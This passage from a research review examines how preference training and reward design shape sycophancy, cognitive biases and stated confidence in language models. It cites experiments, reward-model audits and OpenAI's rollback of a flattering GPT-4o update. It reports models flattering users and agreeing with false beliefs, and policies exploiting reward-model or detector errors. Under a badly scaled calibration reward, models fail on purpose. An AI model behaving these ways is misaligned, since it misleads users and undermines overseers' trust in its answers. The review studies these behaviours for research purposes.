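The theorem also suggests a correction. Among all policies that agree with mistaken users no more often than the base policy does, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia looked for the one closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would produce. They proved that there is exactly one, and that developers could reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer:

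λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative.

In the worked example with a gap of +0.5, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the gap, so the error rate stays at 30%. The correction stops training from making sycophancy worse, but it doesn't reduce the initial sycophancy.

Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so the paper also derives a version with one penalty for all prompts. Both versions need a program that detects whether an answer agrees with the user, and training against that program may teach the model to exploit the program's mistakes. Developers would also need to know which users are wrong, because penalising agreement with users who are right would discourage correct answers.

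The three researchers did not test the penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then had a chat model write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and kept the comment with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the user's opinion had more influence on the tone of the comments under the ordinary reward, but less under the penalised one.

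This is good evidence that a penalty can work at the selection stage. It doesn't test the minimal penalty, because Papadatos and Freedman set the penalty's strength by a rule of thumb, so that it varied about three-quarters as much as the reward. It also doesn't show what happens when a model trains against the probe.

### Where real training departs from the theorem

The formula for π* describes a perfect optimum. Real training stops before reaching it, and a model with limited capacity can't adjust the probability of every answer independently. Reward models learn from a finite number of comparisons, and a policy can find answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

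The theorem also treats each prompt separately, as if training on one prompt had no effect on the answers to any other. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, swapping the labels reversed the effect on sycophancy. This is consistent with the theorem, in which the sign of the preference decides the direction of change. But the theorem can't explain why preferences about ordinary answers should affect how a model responds to a user who objects, because that depends on how the model generalises.

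### What follows for cold biases

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia apply their result only to sycophancy. Extending it to cold biases is an inference, but the mathematics allows it because g can mark a conjunction error instead of agreement. If raters notice an error and penalise it, the reward gap is negative and preference training should make the error rarer. If they miss it, the gap is near zero and training should leave it about as common as before. If they make the same error themselves, the gap is positive and training should make it more common.

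Whether optimising a reward strengthens an error depends on the raters as much as on the bias. A rater trained in statistics would probably mark down a model that calls Linda a feminist bank teller. But if raters chose between the two options as people did in the original experiment, 85% would prefer the conjunction, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.7. At β = 1, optimising that reward would raise a 30% error rate to 71%. Actual raters might do better, because they would be comparing written answers, and an explanation of the conjunction rule could change their minds.

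Raters may share a model's anchoring error without noticing, because they read the anchor too. A rater who has just seen "The slot machine stopped on 114" and doesn't know how old Gandhi was when he died may find 84 more plausible than the correct answer, 78.

The theorem applies to one prompt at a time, but a bias score compares two. Suppose a model picks the biased option on 60% of treatment prompts and 40% of control prompts, a score of 0.20. If raters favour that option equally in both, with a reward gap of 0.5 at β = 1, the shares rise to 71% and 52%, and the score hardly changes. If raters favour it only in the treatment prompts, the score rises to 0.31. Raters therefore strengthen a bias in this sense only if they respond to the misleading element itself, rather than just liking the option.

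Raters can also strengthen an error that they neither notice nor share, if it goes along with something else they like. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer familiar-sounding text, and they model the reward as an answer's true quality plus α × ln π₀(y). With this reward, the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × true quality).

If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, so common answers become more common. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at about 0.6 from one set of ratings and use the formula to explain why chat models give less varied answers. The same formula can be applied to a question with one biased and one unbiased answer of equal rated quality. With α = 0.6 and β = 1, a biased answer given 60% of the time before training would rise to 66%, but one given 30% of the time would fall to 20%. A preference for familiar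 answers would therefore strengthen errors the model usually makes and weaken those it makes only occasionally.

### A test with simulated raters

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the cold-bias prediction in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They converted Malberg and colleagues' test items, which cover 29 biases, into choices between the least and most biased options. They then created artificial preference labels, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train Mistral 7B by reinforcement learning.

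| Labels favouring biased : unbiased option | Unbiased answers after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.4% |
| 1 : 1 | 47.9% |
| 3 : 1 | 1.8% |
| 5 : 1 | 1.8% |

When the labels were evenly split, which implies a reward gap of zero, the model changed little. The small rise may have come from learning the answer format, since the reward included a bonus for readable answers. With three biased labels for every unbiased one, the model almost stopped giving unbiased answers, rather than giving them a quarter of the time. The theorem predicts this kind of exaggeration under strong pressure. A 3 : 1 preference is a reward gap of ln 3, or 1.1, which at β = 1 would still leave about 20% of answers unbiased. Horter and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.04, equivalent to β = 25, at which the ideal optimum would contain almost no unbiased answers.

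They also gave less weight to labels that looked biased. An AI judge estimated which option in each pair was the biased one, and the reward model learned less from labels that favoured that option. With the same 3 : 1 labels, the trained model now gave unbiased answers 67.6% of the time.

The improvement depended heavily on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases where it identified the biased option more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. We would expect this pattern if preference training corrects only the errors that the source of feedback can detect.

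The researchers helped the judge by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse its scores where it was systematically wrong. The task was also easier than real rating because every pair contained one biased and one unbiased option. A human rater may be comparing two long answers that both contain the same error, in which case neither choice penalises the error.

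## What human raters and reward models favour

The theorem of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia describes what happens to an error once feedback rewards it. Whether real feedback rewards errors has to be measured, and most measurements concern agreement with users.

### Agreement in preference data

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer of each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula for the raters' choices:

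P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ αᵢφᵢ)).

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if both have the same amount. The weight αᵢ shows how much the feature matters when all the others are the same.

Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of the raters' choices. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24.

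This analysis does not separate agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes that distinction for three datasets. An AI grader rated each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation) and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched human judgments in 92% to 93% of test cases.

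The gap in the table is how often the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus how often the less agreeable one was.

| Dataset | Who chose | Overall gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

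The two answers were often equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, which is not sycophancy.

Raters' preferences about claims that call for correction differ between the datasets. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured answers that validated them, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. This fits the conjecture of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia that the preference for agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as Arena voters do. But the datasets also contain different prompts and answers, which could explain the difference just as well.

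Sharma and colleagues adjusted for other features but did not separate users who were right from those who were wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did separate them, but the gaps they measured include any preference for other qualities that agreeable answers tend to have, such as warmth. Both analyses found a modest preference for agreeable answers, and neither supports the idea that raters simply reward flattery.

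### Persuasive wrong answers

Sharma and colleagues also tested how well raters resist a persuasive wrong answer. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They compared this answer with a bare correction and with one that explained the mistake.

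The preference model used to train Claude 2 favoured the sycophantic answer over the bare correction 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a bias towards sycophancy than it seems, because only the sycophantic answer gave reasons. When the correction was also explained, the preference model usually favoured it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

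Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, so they are unlikely to have chosen sycophantic answers because they enjoyed agreement. They also had no internet access, and more probably couldn't tell which answer was true or believed the misconception themselves.

Optimising against the same preference model had mixed effects. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers made an earlier Claude model less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but such repetition became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The direction of change depends on more than the reward model, perhaps including the starting model and the prompts.

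### What users reward

Users who bring their own problems to a chatbot have more reason than crowdworkers to enjoy agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that either affirmed their actions or did not.

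Participants rated the affirming model's responses more highly, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In the 2025 preprint of the same title, rated quality was 9% higher and trust was 6% to 9% higher. The affirming model also left participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

People still choose agreement when they can compare it with the alternatives. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that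 their choice gave the most useful advice. A developer who trained a model on such choices would reward it more for making users feel understood than for giving useful advice.

But more sycophancy does not always earn higher ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4 mini four different personas and randomly assigned each participant to one of them. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions, and in another, 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Separately, the researchers measured each persona's accuracy on TruthfulQA when a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer.

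| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Ratings from participants |
|---|---|---|
| Objective (told to put accuracy first) | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the others |
| Baseline (no added instructions) | 59.6% | No detectable difference from the sycophantic personas |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No detectable difference from the baseline |

Training on these ratings would discourage a move towards the objective persona but would not clearly encourage more sycophancy than the model already had. But each study had only about 50 people per persona, so it could easily have missed a small preference for extra sycophancy. The objective persona also pointed out problems in people's reasoning, so its low ratings may partly reflect its manner rather than its accuracy.

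### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI relied on short-term user approval when it released an update to GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and withdrew the update within days, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's usual evaluations mostly looked good before the release. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive response from users.

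By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the behaviour on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

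OpenAI changed several things at once, and neither account reports a test of the thumbs-based reward on its own, so this deployment can't show which change caused the sycophancy.

The episode is better evidence about testing, because it shows that users in a short trial can like a model that its developer soon judges too sycophantic to keep. The trial doesn't show that users liked the model because it was sycophantic, since they may have liked the update's other changes.

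### Biases in reward models

A reward model can learn preferences that its raters don't have. *One Bias After Another* reports an audit of five public reward models and an attempt to correct the biases it found.

The correction removes a direction from a reward model's activations. The researchers found each direction by the same averaging method that Vennemeyer and colleagues used for sycophancy, for example by comparing long and short correct answers to the same questions. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation h with

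h − (p · h)p,

which removes whatever part of h lies along that direction. A reward model can no longer use that part when it scores an answer.

| Preference | What the audit found | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The oldest model favoured long answers; several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer | Reduced |
| Confident wording | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer included an expression of doubt | Reduced in all five |
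| Position | Results varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the right answer | Reduced in three |
| Agreement | Models favoured a user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of questions they could otherwise get right | Persisted |
| Writing style | Rewards rose or fell with an answer's resemblance to a particular language model's style | Persisted |

Developers had trained the newer reward models on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, but this overcorrected some models, which then favoured short answers. With all three new corrections applied, average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

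Agreement was harder to remove because it overlaps with useful information. When the researchers removed the direction for agreement, any drop in the reward models' scores for users' wrong answers came with a drawback, such as lower scores for their right answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found a similar problem with chat models.

Correcting a reward model in an audit also doesn't guarantee that training a model with it will go well. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, an overlapping team, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), trained a small Llama model with one of the audited reward models and subtracted a penalty for length. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84% and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the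 penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that expressions of doubt make answers longer, so the penalty discouraged them.

Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. They proved that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction removes a bias or shifts the problem elsewhere. To find out, researchers have to examine the answers a model gives after optimisation and measure other biases as well as the one they targeted. None of the 30 published corrections the team reviewed came with enough evidence to settle the question. When the team retested the length correction from *One Bias After Another* by selecting the best of many answers, it improved results for four of the five reward models but made them worse in at least one setting.

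Penalising length did not reliably change sycophancy when Lamparth and colleagues tried it, but in other cases a length penalty might favour taking the user's side. Among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

### Correcting raters' cold biases

The preference for certain answer positions is a cold bias, since users have no wish for the answer to be option A. Finding it in reward models doesn't show that human raters have it, because it could come from the language models that reward models are built on.

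To correct for raters' cold biases, Horter and colleagues gave less weight to simulated labels that looked biased, as the previous section described. The weight of each label is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the choice. The threshold θ sets where the weight starts to fall steeply, and k sets how steeply. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, for example, a label with D = 0.1 has a weight of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 has a weight of 0.02.

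Even if three labels favour the biased option for every one that favours the unbiased option, the reward model will learn to score the unbiased option higher if each label for it has more than three times the weight of each label for the biased option. In the example, the label for the unbiased option has about 55 times the weight.

The judge assesses the chosen answer as well as the question. A rater trained in statistics may answer the Linda problem correctly, so giving less weight to every label on such questions would discard the best information about them.

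On the test items from Malberg and colleagues, the method helped at every level of bias tested. It raised the share of unbiased answers from 47.9% under ordinary training to 82.7% with evenly split labels, and from 1.8% to 53.5% with five biased labels for each unbiased one.

The second dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, including anchoring and the conjunction fallacy. When biased labels outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, the model trained with this method answered 49.2% of questions correctly, compared with 9% to 10% after ordinary training. It beat the untrained model by 8.3 percentage points, which could be chance because the test set had only 21 questions.

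The judge for BRU, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, identified the biased option in 98% of pairs. The much smaller Mistral 7B was correct in 82% on the larger dataset, even with the help described in the previous section.

Neither figure is good evidence about ordinary preference data. Every BRU question has a known right answer, so recognising the biased option is nearly the same as answering the question. A judge that can do this 98% of the time could label the data without any raters. The method would be most useful when nobody knows the answer, but the judge's task is much harder then. In the Gandhi example, a single choice of 84 can't show whether the slot machine's number influenced the rater or the rater guessed badly.

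### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may start to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fraction f of the labels comes from stressed raters, and stress raises their probability of choosing such an answer by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. For illustration, if f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a preference of 50% becomes 53%, which is a reward gap of 0.12.

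Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove this shift. It might not make the data much more precise either, because raters who share an employer and a schedule may make similar choices. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 are equivalent to about 48 independent raters, or 1,000/(1 + 199 × 0.1).

So far this is a calculation with assumed values, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have collected no data from raters. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, not preference rating. Their five predictions and measures of emotional style are untested. They plan a pilot study of three versions of Tulu 3 8B, from successive stages of training, to check whether the measures work. The pilot doesn't compare raters, so it could not show that stress had affected anyone's choices.

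The predicted effect is also closer to sycophancy than to a cold error such as anchoring or the conjunction fallacy. Even if stressed raters do reward unconditional validation, we would not know from this whether raters reward those errors.

### The missing experiment on cold errors

Real choices, randomised experiments and reward-model audits provide direct evidence that feedback can reward agreement, although the effect in preference data is small and uneven. The claim that raters reward cold errors is mostly inferred from psychology experiments. People make these errors in the experiments, so raters probably make them too and favour answers that contain them. This is plausible, but raters who compare written answers may make fewer of these errors than the people in those experiments.

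The imbalance is partly due to limits in the existing data. Researchers can look for agreement in any conversation where a user states an opinion, but to detect anchoring in raters, they need choices between the same two answers with and without the anchor, which ordinary preference datasets don't contain.

An experiment could measure how much an anchor changes the reward gap between two answers. Researchers would show half the raters the Gandhi question with the slot machine sentence and the other half the question alone, then ask everyone to choose between 84 and 78 without looking up the answer. Suppose 50% choose 84 when they see the sentence and 40% choose it when they don't. The sentence would then add ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.4/0.6), or 0.41, to the reward gap, and optimising that reward would strengthen anchoring.

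## Rewards for correct answers, calibrated confidence and unbiased choices

Checkable rewards could correct errors that human raters miss, but only if making the error changes the reward. Overconfidence is a good test case because researchers have trained models both with and without a score for confidence.

### Confidence before and after preference training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an early sign that post-training can damage calibration. On a multiple-choice test, the probabilities the base model gave its answers closely matched how often those answers were right, and post-training made the match clearly worse. This was only one test, and a model's calibration can vary widely between sets of questions.

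*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) links poor calibration more directly to preference training. It compares the base Mistral 7B model with a version that had instruction tuning and a version that had both instruction tuning and DPO. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better.

This is probably because text prediction and instruction tuning both use the logarithmic penalty. If the next word is "yes" 60% of the time, the model gets the lowest average penalty by giving "yes" a probability of 60%. DPO's objective doesn't reward matching probabilities to frequencies in this way.

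Those results concern the probabilities a model gives to its answers, but users usually see only the confidence it states in words. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this stated confidence in two pairs of models. One model in each pair had only instruction tuning, and the other also had preference training. The models answered a common-sense quiz and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The models with only instruction tuning used a wide range of ratings, while the preference-trained models mostly gave ratings near 10.

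To look for a cause, the researchers gave reward models two copies of the same answer. One copy ended with a random confidence rating from 7 to 10 and the other with a rating from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the original dataset had marked the answer as worse. Preference data rarely contains numerical ratings, so this doesn't prove that raters like high numbers. The reward models may have learned to favor confident wording and extended that preference to numbers.

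One of their remedies changes the reward during training:

reward = s + 2 × (s − average) × (c − 0.5).

Here s is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence rating, c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and the average is a running average of recent scores. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward for an answer that scores one point above average, and subtracts 0.8 if the answer scores one point below. In tests on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, this method gave better calibration than ordinary preference training, with similar accuracy.

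The formula pushes confidence in a sensible direction, but it has two limits. The reward model still scores the answers, so the language model learns to be confident about answers that score well, whether or not they are true. Also, because the reward is linear in c, the confidence that earns the most reward is always 0% or 100%, depending on whether the expected score is above average.

### A reward for honest confidence

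Basing rewards on answers that can be checked removes the first limit. But the usual version gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, and guessing never lowers the score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a penalty for badly judged confidence:

reward = correct − (q − correct)².

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, introduced in a 1950 paper on weather forecasting.

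Suppose that a model is right 60% of the time on a certain type of question. If it always states 95% confidence, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95², or about 0.36. If it states 60%, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. In general, a model that is right with probability p has an average penalty of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q = p.

A model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, but it would earn no points. A model whose stated confidence matches its chance of being right, p, earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average, which is 0.36 in the example. Since p² grows with p, the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues proved this, and showed that it also holds for some other scoring rules but not for the logarithmic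 penalty used in text prediction. That penalty has no upper limit, so avoiding it can be worth more than a correct answer.

The result also depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty counts double, an honest model's average reward is p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better by failing on purpose on any question it would probably get wrong.

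Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small chat model, on questions about a set of source texts, some of which they had removed. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
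| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the formula predicts, the double penalty did the most relative damage on hard questions. With this penalty, accuracy hardly changed on one set of maths problems but fell almost to zero on another.

By the end of training, models with a badly designed reward sometimes wrote "Unknown" and stated 0% confidence. That is more honest than giving an answer with unjustified confidence, and for some uses it would be an improvement. But a user may well want an answer that has a 40% chance of being right, as long as the model's stated confidence is also 40%.

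### Confidence outside the training tasks

Researchers usually measure calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence. They find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, then average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. A model that always states 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.35.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions, from trivia to maths.

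| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained with the calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training on correctness seems to have taught the model to assign full confidence to every answer. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its calibration error, which is about 93% for the base model and 100% after ordinary training, both on HotpotQA and on the other tasks. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37, apparently only because accuracy rose more than confidence.

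The base model's 0.53 contrasts with the good calibration of other base models because the researchers measured different things. A base model can assign sensible probabilities to possible answers without being able to state a sensible confidence figure when a prompt asks for one.

Training on HotpotQA with the calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on that task and roughly halved it on others. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths instead, the error on other tasks was 0.25, compared with 0.49 after ordinary training. The improvements in calibration and coherence carry over only partly to tasks outside the training set. When the model gave several conflicting answers to one HotpotQA question, its confidence in them added up to about 100%, as it should if exactly one is right. On other tasks, the total was often higher.

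Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison in *RL-ARC* with training on maths problems. For Qwen3 8B, the calibration error on six other tests was 0.34 before training, 0.48 after ordinary training, 0.22 with Damani and colleagues' reward and 0.17 with Lee and Lee's method.

They also found that rewarding calibration can reduce accuracy, although Damani and colleagues' theorem implies that it shouldn't. A version of Llama 8B scored 59.5% on maths after ordinary training but 52.1% with the calibration reward. The theorem describes the best possible model under that reward, and real training may not produce that model. Lee and Lee's method recovered more than half of the loss, reaching 56.7%.

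In this method, the model states one confidence for its answer and another for its reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward falls with the squared gap between the two confidences. When the answer is wrong, the reward falls with the square of the confidence in the reasoning, in addition to the usual Brier penalty.

With these extra penalties, a model no longer earns the highest reward by stating its confidence honestly. For example, if both penalties have a weight of 1 and the model can choose the two figures freely, a model that is right 60% of the time earns the most reward by stating about 48% for its answer. This slight underconfidence may help on unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to be overconfident, but it would be a fault in a model that was already well calibrated.

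Confidence can be well calibrated but uninformative. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has no calibration error, but a user can't tell which of its answers to trust. A second measure gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative. Damani and colleagues' model scored 0.68 on tasks outside HotpotQA, compared with 0.50 after ordinary training.

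Lee and Lee's results for Qwen2.5 7B are less encouraging. On tasks other than maths, their method gave a calibration error of 0.16, compared with 0.50 for ordinary training, but raised the second measure only from 0.50 to 0.54. Most of the improvement in calibration must have come from making the model less confident about everything.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) suggests one reason is that models tend to state the same few numbers for right and wrong answers, even after calibration training. A possible solution is to train a separate numerical output for confidence, instead of having the model write a number as text. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) keeps the written number but trains confidence separately from the answer, and reports better calibration in Llama and Qwen models with no loss of accuracy.

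### How often current models guess

Public tests can encourage guessing, just as rewards do. If a ranking counts only right answers, a developer gains nothing when its model declines to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that such rankings probably help explain why leading models still state falsehoods so often. Their test subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and does not penalize declining to answer.

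The test also has a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right, including partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rate, 4%, in the current ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 57%. Even the most accurate model therefore answers wrongly more often than it declines. The very small LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest hallucination rates, 8%, so a low rate doesn't show that a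 model has wide knowledge.

The rate doesn't measure calibration, because the test doesn't compare stated confidence with accuracy. Calling the wrong answers guesses is also an interpretation, since some may have been well supported by the information available to the model. These are finished models, so the differences between them could come from any stage of training. Still, the rates of leading models differ by more than a factor of ten, which shows that capable models don't inevitably guess.

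### Do checkable rewards reduce cold biases?

If some training questions contain misleading numbers, rewarding correct answers should discourage a model from anchoring on those numbers. It is less clear whether a model that learns this from maths and code will also ignore an irrelevant number when it suggests a marketing budget, where there is no stored solution to check its answer against.

Comparisons between finished models have had mixed results. Reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) showed less anchoring than most others in the slot-machine experiment. Jhang cites Takenami and colleagues (2025), who found the same in price negotiations. He also cites Lou and Sun (2026), who found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when they were prompted to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

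Even a consistent difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones would have several possible explanations, because they usually differ in size, training text, training on checkable rewards, and how much they write before answering. To separate the effects of the last two, researchers need to compare the same starting model with and without the reward training, and test each version with and without extended reasoning.

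In an experiment of this kind, Damani and colleagues asked the models trained with and without the calibration reward to state their confidence, either directly or after writing an analysis of their own uncertainty. The table gives the calibration error on tasks outside HotpotQA.

| Reward during training | No analysis | Written analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.26 | 0.21 |

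Most of the improvement came from changing the reward used in training, which lowered the error by 0.18 to 0.20. Analyzing uncertainty lowered it by 0.05 to 0.07.

The evidence on cold biases so far mostly concerns the effect of reasoning. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any of the six biases in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, and in the deer dilemma and similar pairs it reduced omission bias but increased action bias. These comparisons use the same model with different amounts of reasoning, so they can't show how training had already affected its biases. A model that learned in training to ignore irrelevant numbers might ignore them whether or not it reasons at length.

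Some indirect evidence suggests that the effects of checkable rewards spread unevenly to other tasks. Training on HotpotQA raised accuracy there by 23 percentage points, but average accuracy on other tasks by less than one. In Lee and Lee's experiments, ordinary training on maths raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on other tasks from 43.5% to 47.6%, but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 51.4% to 47.2%. Resistance to anchoring may therefore not carry over reliably either. However, these are small models with narrow training, and developers train leading models on a much wider range of tasks.

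Framing and order effects are a further problem because many of the questions used to test for them have no right answer. A program could still check consistency, for instance by showing a model two essays in both orders and giving a reward only if it prefers the same essay each time. That would discourage a preference for whichever essay comes first. But it would also reward a model that always preferred the longer essay, so developers would need independent evidence of quality to avoid replacing one bias with another.

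### Training on choices that follow from a goal

Another way to train on questions without a right answer is to state a goal and compute which choice serves it best. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with economic games, where two players' choices determine how much each gets. They found that GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded too little when the payoffs changed. They then fine-tuned two versions of the model on computed choices and the reasoning behind them.

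One version learned to maximise its own payoff, while the other also gave weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it did. Suppose two players get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $5. A selfish player will defect against a player who cooperates, because $5 is more than $3. Now suppose a player gives a weight of k to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it did, and 1 − k to its actual payoff. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 5(1 − k) + k, or 5 − 4k, while cooperating is worth 3 because both payoffs are $3. The player cooperates when k is more than one half.

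In the games, the fine-tuned versions followed their goals more consistently than the original model. The training also changed their behaviour in tasks outside the training data. In one of these, the models set prices for two competing firms under prompts that encouraged either collusion or competition.

| Model | Prompt that encourages collusion | Prompt that encourages competition |
|---|---|---|
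| Original GPT-4o | Close to the monopoly price | Slightly above the competitive price |
| Self-interested version | Moderately above the competitive price | At the competitive price |
| Moral version | Above the competitive price, but the lowest of the three | Well below the competitive price |

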